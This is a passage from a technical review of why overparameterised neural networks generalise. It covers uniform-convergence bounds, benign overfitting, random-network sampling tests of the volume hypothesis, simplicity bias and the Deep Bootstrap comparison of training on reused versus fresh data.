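Glasgow and colleagues proved that every classifier with a margin close enough to the maximum generalises when the noise is weak enough. In this problem, generalisation depends on how close the margin is to the largest that the training set allows, rather than on its absolute size. Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin slowly for linear classifiers and does not always reach it for deep networks. Glasgow and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer networks whose units raise the ReLU output to a power between 1 and 2. For ordinary ReLU units,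 their theory gives no range of problems in which the maximum-margin network generalises but uniform convergence fails.

### Replacing the classifier with a simpler one

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) accepts that uniform convergence can fail for the learned classifier. It proposes applying uniform convergence to a *surrogate*, a second classifier that behaves like the first on new data but depends less on the details of the training set. The test error of the learned classifier is then at most the surrogate's test error plus the difference between the two.

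One example uses strings of bits, with the label showing whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is right on every string except the opposites of its training strings (every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0). With 1,000 training strings of 60 bits, it errs on at most 1,000 of about 10¹⁸ possible strings. But the set of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the original training set, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound.

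The surrogate erases the first k bits of each training string and refills them at random for each prediction. It rarely errs on any particular string, because the refilled bits would have to match that string's opposite. Its average test error is the same as the original's, and uniform convergence works for it. With 60-bit strings and 1,000 examples, erasing 20 bits gives a bound of about 1% on the expected generalisation gap, and erasing 30 gives less than 0.001%.

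The approach separates what uniform convergence can explain from what it can't, but it requires finding a suitable surrogate and proving that it behaves like the original. Both steps are easy in the bit-string example because the errors are known exactly. For a deep network, the surrogate would be something like the large-scale part of the function that Nagarajan and Kolter describe, and nobody has a way to extract it.

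### When some labels are wrong

The labels in the examples so far contain no mistakes. Suppose instead that a random share q of labels is wrong, in both the training set and new data, and that the correct label is still the most likely one for every input. Then every classifier has a test error of at least q, because even one that always gives the correct label disagrees with a share q of the labels. An interpolating network has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least q, however much training data it has.

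A bound on the gap between training and test error usually shrinks to zero as the training set grows, so constant factors only affect how much data one needs. For networks that interpolate noisy data, the bound can't shrink below the noise rate q, so constant factors matter however much data there is. If q is 20%, the best possible bound approaches 20%, and a bound five times too large approaches 100%, which is vacuous. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) quotes Belkin as saying that there are no uniform bounds with tight enough constants "and no reason they should exist".

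The argument proves nothing when the labels are clean, and it doesn't show how close to q the test error can get. Theorists know how close it can get almost exactly for one method.

### Benign overfitting

In linear regression with more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the training set exactly, and gradient descent from zero on the squared error finds the shortest of them. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when this solution predicts a noisy linear target almost as well as the true function does, despite fitting all the noise. They call this *benign overfitting*.

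Whether it happens depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. The number of high-variance directions must be small compared with the number of examples, and so must the total variance. The low-variance directions must far outnumber the examples and have fairly similar variances.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the noise has variance 1. The target depends with weight 1 on a single direction of variance 1, and there are 100,000 other directions with variance 0.0001 each. The weak parts of any two inputs, meaning their components in these 100,000 directions, are almost perpendicular. To fit the noise in one example, the solution adds a small multiple of that example's weak part to the weights, which hardly affects the predictions for the others. A new input is almost perpendicular to all these additions, so they hardly affect its prediction either.

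- The fitted noise raises the test loss by about n/p, where p is the number of weak directions. Here that is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01.
- The weak directions also take over some of the signal. The weight on the strong direction shrinks to about n/(n + 10) of its true value, or 99%, where 10 is the total variance of the weak directions. This costs only about 0.0001.

The test loss is therefore about 1.01, although the training loss is 0 and the best possible test loss is 1. If there were only as many directions as examples, all with equal variance, the extra loss would be at least a fixed fraction of the noise.

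Bartlett and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the harm from noise, which show that fitting noise harmlessly requires many weak directions. This requirement is very restrictive if the input has infinitely many dimensions and its distribution stays fixed as the data grow. Variances that fall like 1/(k·ln²k), where k is the rank of the direction, satisfy it, but those that fall like 1/k^1.1 do not. If the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples, many more patterns of variance satisfy it.

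Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models with a huge number of features, and the variances of those features can fall slowly. But the theorem assumes that the input is a linear mixture of independent variables, which these features are not, so the researchers say it doesn't directly apply to deep networks. Overfitting can also do harm, as it did when Boursier and Flammarion's regression networks interpolated.

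### Uniform convergence for functions that fit the data

Benign overfitting is a hard case for uniform convergence because the generalisation gap approaches the noise variance, not zero. Negrea and colleagues proved that a two-sided bound for any class that usually contains the shortest solution can't stay at or below 1.5 times the noise variance in the limit. They applied uniform convergence to a surrogate, the shortest solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the targets, and calculated the extra loss from the noise directly. They corrected the theorem after another researcher found an error, and it now needs the same conditions as Bartlett and colleagues' result.

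Another way is to cover only the functions that fit the training set at hand. This excludes cases like the flipped set, which the classifier gets entirely wrong. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every weight vector that has length at most B and fits the training set exactly has

test loss ≤ (1 + a small term) × B² × (average squared length of an input) / n.

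To use it, one needs to know how long the shortest solution is. Fitting the noise makes it longer, by about σ√(n/v), where σ² is the noise variance and v is the total variance of the weak directions. A more precise version of the bound replaces the average squared length of an input with v. If the true weights have length |w*|, the bound becomes

(σ + |w*|·√(v/n))².

In the example above, this bound is (1 + √(10/1,000))² = 1.21, leaving out the terms that vanish with more data. This is more than the actual 1.01 but far from vacuous, and the bound converges to the noise variance as v/n shrinks. It also covers longer solutions, and is 21% higher for one that is 10% longer than the shortest, so the guarantee of good predictions here comes from the length of the weights.

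This seems to conflict with a theorem that Peter Bartlett and Philip Long prove in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), which shows that bounds of a common type must sometimes be very loose for the shortest solution. Koehler and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only bounds that don't use the training error, while their bound requires that error to be zero. Their result is narrower, though, because the proof relies on Gaussian inputs. Glasgow and colleagues also cite work on a related model in which bounds of this kind remain loose for the shortest solution.

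*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to inputs that aren't Gaussian and to solutions that are shortest by other measures of length, and proves benign overfitting for a family of these measures. It also finds that when length is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results. This bears on neural networks because methods such as Adam tend towards solutions that are small by a different measure from gradient descent's.

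### Bounds that would be tight everywhere

The theorems above concern uniform convergence or the size of the weights. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider every bound computable from the training set and the learned function. They call such a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true test error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound of this kind is uniformly tight for overparameterised models.

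Suppose all examples, including new ones, come from a set of 100,000 pictures, and the model can produce every possible two-way labelling of that set. Someone picks the true labelling at random and gives 50,000 randomly drawn examples to one of two learners.

- The lucky learner has a favourite labelling, which happens to be the true one. It returns this labelling whenever it fits the examples, so its test error is 0.
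- The guessing learner picks at random among the labellings that fit the examples. It gets about half of the pictures it hasn't seen wrong, so its test error is at least about 25%.

Both learners fit the training set perfectly. Given the examples, every labelling that fits them is equally likely to be the true one, and the guessing learner picks among these labellings with equal probability. Pairs of training set and learned function therefore follow the same distribution in both cases, and a formula that uses only these two things can't distinguish the learners. The number it gives is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for one of them.

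If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, any such formula is off by at least about 1/8 for roughly half of the algorithm-distribution pairs the theorem considers.

Margin bounds fail in a simpler way. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and labelled by a hyperplane through its centre, a learner that always returns this hyperplane has zero test error. But some training points will almost certainly lie very close to the hyperplane, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large. This doesn't contradict Larsen and Schalburg's proof that their margin bound is tight, because the proof concerns only the worst distribution at each margin.

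An explanation of generalisation doesn't need to be uniformly tight. The lucky learner succeeds by coincidence, and no theory should predict its success from 50,000 random labels. The theorem also gives equal weight to all labellings, almost all of which are random noise, whereas the labels of photographs follow patterns. Gastpar and colleagues think their result partly explains why the measures in Jiang and colleagues' study were not tight. But that study used ordinary training on real pictures, a tiny fraction of the cases the theorem covers.

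The theorem implies that a bound needs an assumption about the data or the algorithm to be uniformly tight. The Occam bound, for example, makes its assumption through the choice of P, so it is informative if the true function has a high P and vacuous for the lucky learner. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. They accept that others may consider uniform tightness unimportant, or dispute which published bounds their theorem covers.

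### Bounds that also use the algorithm

The lucky and guessing learners are different algorithms, so a formula that takes the algorithm as an input could give them different bounds. For some algorithms, a tight bound of this kind is easy to find. If an algorithm always returns the same function, its training error is a good estimate of its test error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that an algorithm that learns certain families of functions well can't have a bound that is tight for every distribution.

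Their example is *parity functions*, which output whether a string of d bits has an odd number of 1s in some chosen set of positions. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. With fewer than d examples, several parity functions always fit the data. An algorithm that can learn from so few examples must prefer some parity functions over others.

Suppose the training set fits a function that the algorithm prefers, so the algorithm learns it. The test error is 0 if this is the true function and 50% if the true function is a different one that also fits. The algorithm, the training set and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the test error is off by at least 25 points in one of them. For every deterministic algorithm with this kind of preference and at least six examples, there is a distribution on which any estimate is off by at least 25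 points with probability at least 0.32. In a version with 11 labels, the estimate is off by at least 45 points with probability above 0.4, which is hardly better than guessing at random between the two possible test errors.

A held-out validation set avoids the problem because it provides new information about the true function, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm works. The other way to avoid it is to show that the algorithm can't learn any family of functions that meets the theorem's conditions. Neural networks can represent parity functions, and researchers have designed special networks that learn them with SGD. Ordinary networks have trouble even with the parity of seven bits, so the theorem may not apply to them. Proving this would require ruling out every suitable family, and parity functions are only one.

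## Tests of simplicity as the explanation

If networks generalise because their architecture favours simple functions, a network that fits the training data should usually predict well on new data even if training didn't produce it. Researchers have tested this with *guess and check*, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network only if it labels every training example correctly, and repeats. The procedure uses no gradients, so the average test accuracy of the kept networks is that of a typical network that fits the data.

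The idea under test is the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights with zero training error. Gradient descent would then find a network that generalises well because most of the networks that fit the data do.

### Guess and check against gradient descent

Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, works only for tiny training sets. Coin flips would match 16 two-way labels about once in 65,536 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues used the method on problems of this size. They found that randomly drawn networks and SGD-trained networks had similar test accuracy when their losses were about the same after a correction for the size of the weights. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

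Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell zeros from sevens, and collected 2,000 networks with each method that fit 16 MNIST training images. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, spread evenly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a ReLU layer never changes which label has the highest score.

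The large starting weights had hurt SGD's performance. They make the scores large, so the loss is almost zero as soon as all 16 images are classified correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stalls while the decision boundary is still close to some of the images. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted every training image, and further training raised their test accuracy in almost every case. On this problem, the networks that generalise best take up only a small part of the space of networks that fit the training data.

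A second problem was that the result depended on how the loss was corrected for weight size. Chiang and colleagues divided the scores by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and found that wider random networks did better at a given corrected loss. Peleg and Hein found the opposite when they divided by the steepest slope of the network's output at any training or test image, which estimates its Lipschitz constant. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main findings on plain test accuracy, which needs no correction.

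By that measure, making the network wider helped SGD but hardly affected guess and check. It also did not change the share of random networks that fit the training set. Adding layers made the random networks worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture. They got similar results with fully connected and small residual networks, but they used at most 32 training images and do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

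### Counting networks instead of guessing them

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion with methods from statistical physics. They estimated the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test performance. On tasks that included spiral-shaped data, house prices and handwritten digits, the most common networks with low training loss did at least as well as those SGD found. But their digit classifier had 362 weights for 250 training images, so it was far smaller relative to its training set than the image classifiers that the volume hypothesis is meant to explain. The advantage of typical networks was also smaller in wider networks.

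Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two studies used very different amounts of data, and tested sizes in between. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Guess and check can't handle this, since a function that guessed labels would fit 300 images once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. Restricting every weight to +1 or −1 makes the networks countable too. The algorithm works as follows:

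1. Keep an estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Start with equal values.
2. Flip a few weights at random and work out the new combination.
3. Accept the flip with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk is then more likely to enter rare combinations than common ones.
4. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor slightly above 1. This factor starts at about 2.7 and shrinks over time.
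5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

The walk visits the combinations evenly only when g, the estimate of each combination's size, is right. Otherwise it visits those with underestimated sizes too often. Among networks with no training errors, a typical network has the test accuracy with the largest g. The longest run took 645 hours.

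The base network had 75,958 weights. A deeper version with an extra convolutional layer had 76,282, and a wider one had 151,862. Each cell of the table gives test accuracy in percent for the typical random network, then for gradient descent on the whole training set, then for SGD.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
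| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

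Training beat random sampling in every case, but its lead shrank as the data grew. Averaged over the six rows, full gradient descent's lead fell from 26.8 points to 13.6 and then 10.7, and SGD's fell from 23.2 to 10.2 and then 8.5. In four of the 12 comparisons, however, the lead widened between 300 and 600 images. Some of these changes may be noise, because the accuracy of trained networks varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points in one case.

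Whether gradient descent's lead shrinks also depends on how you measure it. On MNIST, the typical random base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the one trained by full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three MNIST networks but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so the table does not show whether random networks catch up.

The architecture contributes a great deal to generalisation, since a typical network that fits 600 training images gets 66% to 77% of new images right, compared with 10% for guessing. Wider random networks did better in five of the six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no effect of width. Nobody has run the comparison with tens of thousands of images, and Pakman and colleagues point out that networks with binary weights differ from the usual kind of network.

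### Why a typical fitting network can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random fitting networks generalise under one assumption about the data. Suppose a small ReLU network of width w and depth d computes the true function closely. Now draw the weights of a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from all the settings within fixed limits that fit n training examples. With high probability, the chance that this network gets a new example wrong is at most of order

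w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of inputs and outputs.

This follows from placing a copy of the small network in w units of each layer of the large one. The other units don't disturb the copy if their weights into it and into the output are close to zero, and their own incoming weights can take any value. This restricts only about w·W of the W² weights in a layer, and any extra layers pass the copy's values on. The share of the weight space that computes the true function therefore shrinks exponentially with w·W·D instead of W²·D. As in the Occam bound, the logarithm of this share divided by n limits the error.

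For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units and a true function that needs a width of 10, w·W·D is 100,000. That is a hundredth of the network's ten million weights, but the bound is still vacuous for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required weights from a finite list of values. With continuous weights, the weights that copy the small network exactly have zero volume, so the small network must also tolerate slight errors in its weights, which the factor d accounts for.

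Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to training sets in which an adversary has changed some of the labels. Their proof fits the wrong labels by adding narrow spikes to the small network, much like the irregularities Nagarajan and Kolter suspect around training points. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is about W·ε. For a width of 1,000, the limit is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

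### Tasks that need more complex functions

The theorem assumes that a small network explains the data. If this holds for only some tasks, the usual bias towards simple functions should help on those and hurt on others. Shah and colleagues had already built datasets on which it hurts. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the same effect on a range of tasks. For each task, they learned a separate activation function, the curve that turns a unit's input into its output. On image classification, the best curves were nearly identical to ReLU and its smooth relative GeLU. On several other tasks, the learned curves outperformed ReLU by biasing networks towards more complex functions.

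An overly strong preference for simplicity could also do harm by making complex functions hard to find. Mingard and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because they could not make their networks' preference much stronger.

Other evidence supports the simplicity explanation on tasks where one would expect it to hold. The polynomial-degree measure of Zhang and colleagues had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10. It also correlated positively with the gap among versions of a larger model fine-tuned on ImageNet, where sharpness correlated in the wrong direction in the main comparison.

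The best strength of simplicity bias varies even among image tasks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions. They replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function in the residual networks and rescaled the layer normalisation in a vision transformer. They measured simplicity as the network's sensitivity to coarse changes in an image divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to as much as 2.42 in a 50-layer network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

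A stronger preference for simplicity helped a little on ordinary and slightly shifted data. The 50-layer network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets of the same kind rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the residual networks did best with only mild smoothing, and the transformer did best with a weaker preference for simplicity than it started with.

The smoothing that gave the 50-layer network its best ordinary accuracy lowered its accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6% under an attack that uses the network's gradients to find small harmful changes to an image. Making the transformer more complex raised its accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5%. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that resisting attacks requires complex decision boundaries. But a smoother network may also give the attacker more useful gradients, and there was no such clear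 trend under an attack that uses no gradients.

### Data that are easy to memorise

How strongly training favours simple functions also depends on where the inputs lie. Gradient descent can settle only where the loss surface is not too curved. On the parabola ½λx², a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot further and further once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies all two-layer ReLU networks whose curvature stays below this limit. The limit acts as a penalty on each unit's weights, and the penalty is heavier for units that respond to more training examples. A unit that responds to a single example can therefore have large weights with almost no penalty, and such units are good at memorising.

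If the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest, so every example can have its own unit. Liang and colleagues construct networks that fit the training examples on a sphere and still stay below the curvature limit. When the inputs are spread throughout a ball, a cut near the middle leaves many examples on each side, and the penalty works. Their guarantee weakens steadily as the data move outwards to the surface. *Shatterability* is their term for how easily flat cuts can isolate examples in a dataset.

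Photographs probably occupy a space with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If the inputs lie in a few balls of dimension m inside a much larger space, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the larger space's dimension. This is slow, since with 50,000 examples the factor is still about 0.26 for m = 2 and 0.64 for m = 10.

The construction on the sphere shows that gradient descent could stay at a network that memorises, but not that it must end up at one. Still, the result fits Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' finding that networks learn to fit Gaussian noise sooner than photographs with random labels, since nearly all Gaussian points in many dimensions lie close to a sphere.

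### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different objection to the simplicity explanation, which would apply even if every experiment had supported it. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a *class* of functions, whose members can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose you write down 1,000 bizarre rules before seeing any data, and one of them then fits 1,000 examples perfectly. Because there are so few rules, the Occam bound with equal shares limits that rule's error to (ln 1,000 + ln 100)/1,000, or about 1.2%, with 99% confidence.

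The newer accounts instead attribute generalisation to a property of the single function learned, such as smoothness, small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links such a property to low test error in the way that existing theorems link the capacity of a class of functions to it. They argue that calling the property "simplicity" makes an assumption about the world look like an application of Occam's razor.

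Description length depends on the language of the description. You could design a programming language with a one-letter command that prints 50,000 particular random labels for the CIFAR-10 images. In that language, the function that memorises them is simple. Any two general-purpose languages agree on description lengths up to a fixed constant, the length of a program that translates between them, and the dependence on language is usually dismissed for that reason. Here, though, the translator has to contain the labels, so the constant is about 166,000 bits. That is too large for description length to predict which functions will generalise from 50,000 examples.

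### Whether the match does the explaining

The Occam bound gives each function its own guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the function's share P, not on its simplicity. The proof requires only that the shares are fixed before anyone sees the data and add up to at most 1, so simple functions need not have the larger shares. In the earlier example of functions of seven binary inputs, with 100 training examples, a function with a 1% share that fits them all has an error of at most 9.2%, with 99% confidence, whether its outputs are all the same or a random string of 128 bits. If all 2¹²⁸ functions have equal shares, the limit is 93% for each of them, which is vacuous.

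In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues say that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have large shares, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem. This correctly describes when the bounds are useful, but the guarantee does not need the assumption. Lotfi and colleagues' limit of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 error requires no assumption about photographs except that the examples are independent draws from one source. We do not need to assume that a short description fits the data, because Lotfi and colleagues found one. However, the theorem does not explain why functions with large shares fit photographs.

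The shares add up to 1, so raising one function's share lowers others. If a learner faces many tasks and the true function varies between them, the average of ln(1/P) is lowest when each function's share equals how often it is the true one. The best P therefore favours simple functions only if they are more often the true ones. The function that outputs 1 when its input has an odd number of 1s has a short description, but that is a poor guide to how well networks will learn it. Its small share under random weights predicts that they will have trouble.

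Simplicity bias would be a circular explanation if the only evidence that the bias matches the task were that the network generalises. Pakman and colleagues make a similar complaint about the volume hypothesis. Whether a setting of the weights generalises depends on the true function, which the training set does not determine, so saying that settings that generalise fill most of the space comes close to restating what needs explaining. They prefer to start from the architecture's bias towards certain functions, which one can measure without knowing the task.

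Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimates avoid the circularity because they use only the architecture and the training labels. Under these estimates, the MNIST labels were far more probable than random ones, so the match between architecture and task explains a good deal of the generalisation on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 labels were only slightly more probable than random ones, so either training explains most of the generalisation on CIFAR-10, or the infinitely wide networks used in the estimates lack some relevant property of real ones.

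The match between neural networks' simplicity bias and real data still needs explaining. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it too sweeping to say that the world itself is simple. They also note that the success of machine learning can't be both the evidence for a simple world and the thing a simple world explains. Another possibility is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, though this fits curated image collections better than text from the internet. A more modest approach is to look for the relevant structure one domain at a time. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that natural images share particular statistical regularities, including correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This could explain why ReLU networks do well on images and less well on some other tasks,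 but it means giving up the general claim that simpler functions predict better.

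## Comparing training on reused data with training on fresh data

Margin and simplicity accounts both try to explain the generalisation gap. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, argue that for large networks this is an unhelpful thing to study. The usual split is

test error = training error + generalisation gap.

Test error is usually split into training error plus the generalisation gap. When a network fits its training data perfectly, the training error is zero, so the gap equals the test error and everything that needs explaining is still in one term. "The Deep Bootstrap Framework" proposes a different split, which compares training a network on reused data with training the same network on fresh data.

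### The two worlds

In the *Real World*, someone draws n training examples, and SGD takes all its batches from them, reusing each example many times. In the *Ideal World*, the same architecture trains for the same number of steps with the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate, but every batch consists of examples that the network has never seen. Then, after any number of steps t,

Real World test error = Ideal World test error + bootstrap error.

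The *bootstrap error* is the difference between the two networks. It is named after a statistical method that resamples a finite dataset as a stand-in for drawing new data.

The Ideal World has no generalisation gap, because each batch is new and its error, measured before the step, equals the test error on average. Only the speed at which training lowers the error matters there. Nakkiran and colleagues claim that the bootstrap error is small in realistic settings up to the *stopping time*, the step at which Real World training error falls to 1%.

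During the first pass through the training set the claim is trivial, since nothing has repeated yet. It becomes surprising later, when the Real World network makes far fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones. By the stopping time, it has almost nothing left to learn from its examples, so its test error should stay about the same from then on. The Ideal World network can keep improving. If the claim holds, then

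final Real World test error ≈ Ideal World test error at the stopping time.

Test error is therefore low when a network learns quickly on fresh data and takes many steps to fit its training set. Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun made a similar comparison for simpler models in 2004.

This split gives a very different result from the usual one when labels are random. Nakkiran points out in 2022 slides on the framework that a network trained on random ten-way labels has a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points but a bootstrap error of about zero. Its test error is 90% in both worlds, because a network can't learn to predict random labels from fresh examples either.

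### Why the comparison uses soft-error

*Soft-error* is one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label, averaged over examples. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on a picture of a cat, its soft-error on that picture is 0.3, but its ordinary test error is 0.

Networks that fit unreliable labels perfectly can reproduce the pattern of errors on new data. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as animals or objects, but labelled each cat as an object with probability 30%. Only 3% of all labels were wrong, and no label identified cats. They trained a wide residual network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. On new images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and classified the other animals about as well as usual. The best possible classifier would call every cat an animal,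 because most cats have that label.

Another experiment kept all ten classes but gave a share p of the training pictures in one class the label of another. As p rose from 0 to 1, the network made the same mistake on new pictures from that class at a rate that rose roughly in step with p. The best possible classifier would never make the mistake while p was below one half and would always make it once p was above one half. The interpolating network behaves as if it drew a random label for each new picture, with the same frequencies as in the training data.

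This holds only for distinctions that the network can learn. A fully connected network can't reliably tell cats from dogs, and its mistakes were not confined to cats. A residual network didn't reproduce the wrong labels when training stopped before it had fitted them. Nakkiran and Bansal also found this behaviour in decision trees and kernel methods, and they proved a version of it for the method that copies the label of the nearest training example.

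In the Ideal World, the network sees each wrong label only once, so it cannot memorise it. With enough data and a large enough network, its probabilities for a cat should approach 0.7 for "animal" and 0.3 for "object", so it should always answer "animal". If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, the errors on cats are as follows.

| | Ideal World | Real World |
|---|---|---|
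| Answer for a new cat | always "animal", with probability 0.7 | "animal" for 70% of cats and "object" for 30%, each with near certainty |
| Test error | 30% | 42% |
| Soft-error | 42% | 42% |

The 42% is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, the chance that two independent draws of the label disagree. The worlds would stay 12 points apart in test error on cats however much data and however large a network one used, but they agree in soft-error. Two worlds can therefore match in soft-error and still differ in the number of mistakes, which is usually what matters to a user. If every picture has one unambiguous label, the difference in test error disappears in the limit, because a random draw and the most likely label are then the same.

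### The measurements

Ideal World training needs far more labelled data than ordinary datasets contain. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore built CIFAR-5m, a dataset of about 6 million pictures produced by an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by another network. According to Nakkiran's slides, a wide residual network trained on 50,000 of these pictures classifies 91.2% of real CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so the synthetic pictures resemble the originals fairly closely.

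In the main experiment, the Real World network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and the Ideal World network trained on 5 million images once, so both took the same number of steps. Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021), in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, report that the two had very similar test errors throughout training. This held for a residual network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, even though these differed a good deal from one another. The architectures that learned faster from fresh images also had lower test error when they trained on reused ones.

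To check that this didn't depend on a few well-known designs, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained 500 randomly generated architectures in both worlds. The two soft-errors for each architecture were often within 3 percentage points of each other. The soft-errors also stayed close when the researchers varied the optimiser, learning rate and model size.

A second set of experiments used 155,000 real photographs from ImageNet, grouped into two classes, dogs and birds. The Real World networks trained on 10,000 of them for 120 epochs, and the Ideal World networks trained on all 155,000 for just under 8. The Ideal World training was only an approximation, because it still used each photograph several times.

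CIFAR-5m may make the Real and Ideal Worlds match more closely than they would on real data. The generator learned from only 50,000 pictures, so 5 million of its samples probably contain less variety than 5 million photographs. That would limit the Ideal World network's accuracy and shrink the bootstrap error. The labels come from a neural network, so they lack the inconsistency of human labels, and another network can presumably learn them easily. The experiment on dog and bird images avoids both problems, but its Ideal World network trains on 155,000 images instead of an unlimited supply.

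Pretraining, which means first training a network on a different and usually larger dataset, fits the framework well. Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet generalised better on CIFAR-10 than those trained from scratch, and they also learned correspondingly faster in the Ideal World. Sedghi and Nakkiran conclude that pretraining helps mainly by making the network learn faster. Data augmentation helps mainly by making the training set slower to fit.

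### A convolutional network and the fully connected network that contains it

In another experiment, which bears directly on implicit bias, Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 6,563,498 parameters and a fully connected one with 1,170,419,722, about 178 times as many. With suitable weights, the fully connected network can compute anything the convolutional network computes.

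Both networks reach zero training error in the Real World, but the convolutional network has lower test error. The usual explanation is that the training loss has many minima, and SGD on the convolutional network finds one that generalises better. The fully connected network could represent the same solution, but SGD doesn't find it.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the two networks in the Ideal World, where the loss is the test loss, so a solution that fits the training set but generalises badly is not a minimum. The convolutional network's test error fell faster there, and each Real World network stayed close to its Ideal World counterpart until it had fitted its training set. They argue that the convolutional network generalises better because it learns more in the available steps, an explanation that doesn't require SGD to choose between minima.

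This changes what needs explaining, because we can now describe the difference between the architectures without mentioning minima of the training loss. It also fits a later result from *Beyond Implicit Bias*, a 2023 paper that compares the two kinds of training on CIFAR-5m. The paper argues that the noise from small batches, which researchers often credit with steering SGD towards better minima, matters little when every example is fresh. But the architecture still matters, and the earlier experiment doesn't explain why a network that applies the same filters across the whole image learns photographs so much faster than one that could learn to do so.

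### Where the two worlds separate

The bootstrap error isn't small for every learning method. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of linear regression, where the Ideal World does much better than the Real World when the target is exactly a linear function of the inputs.

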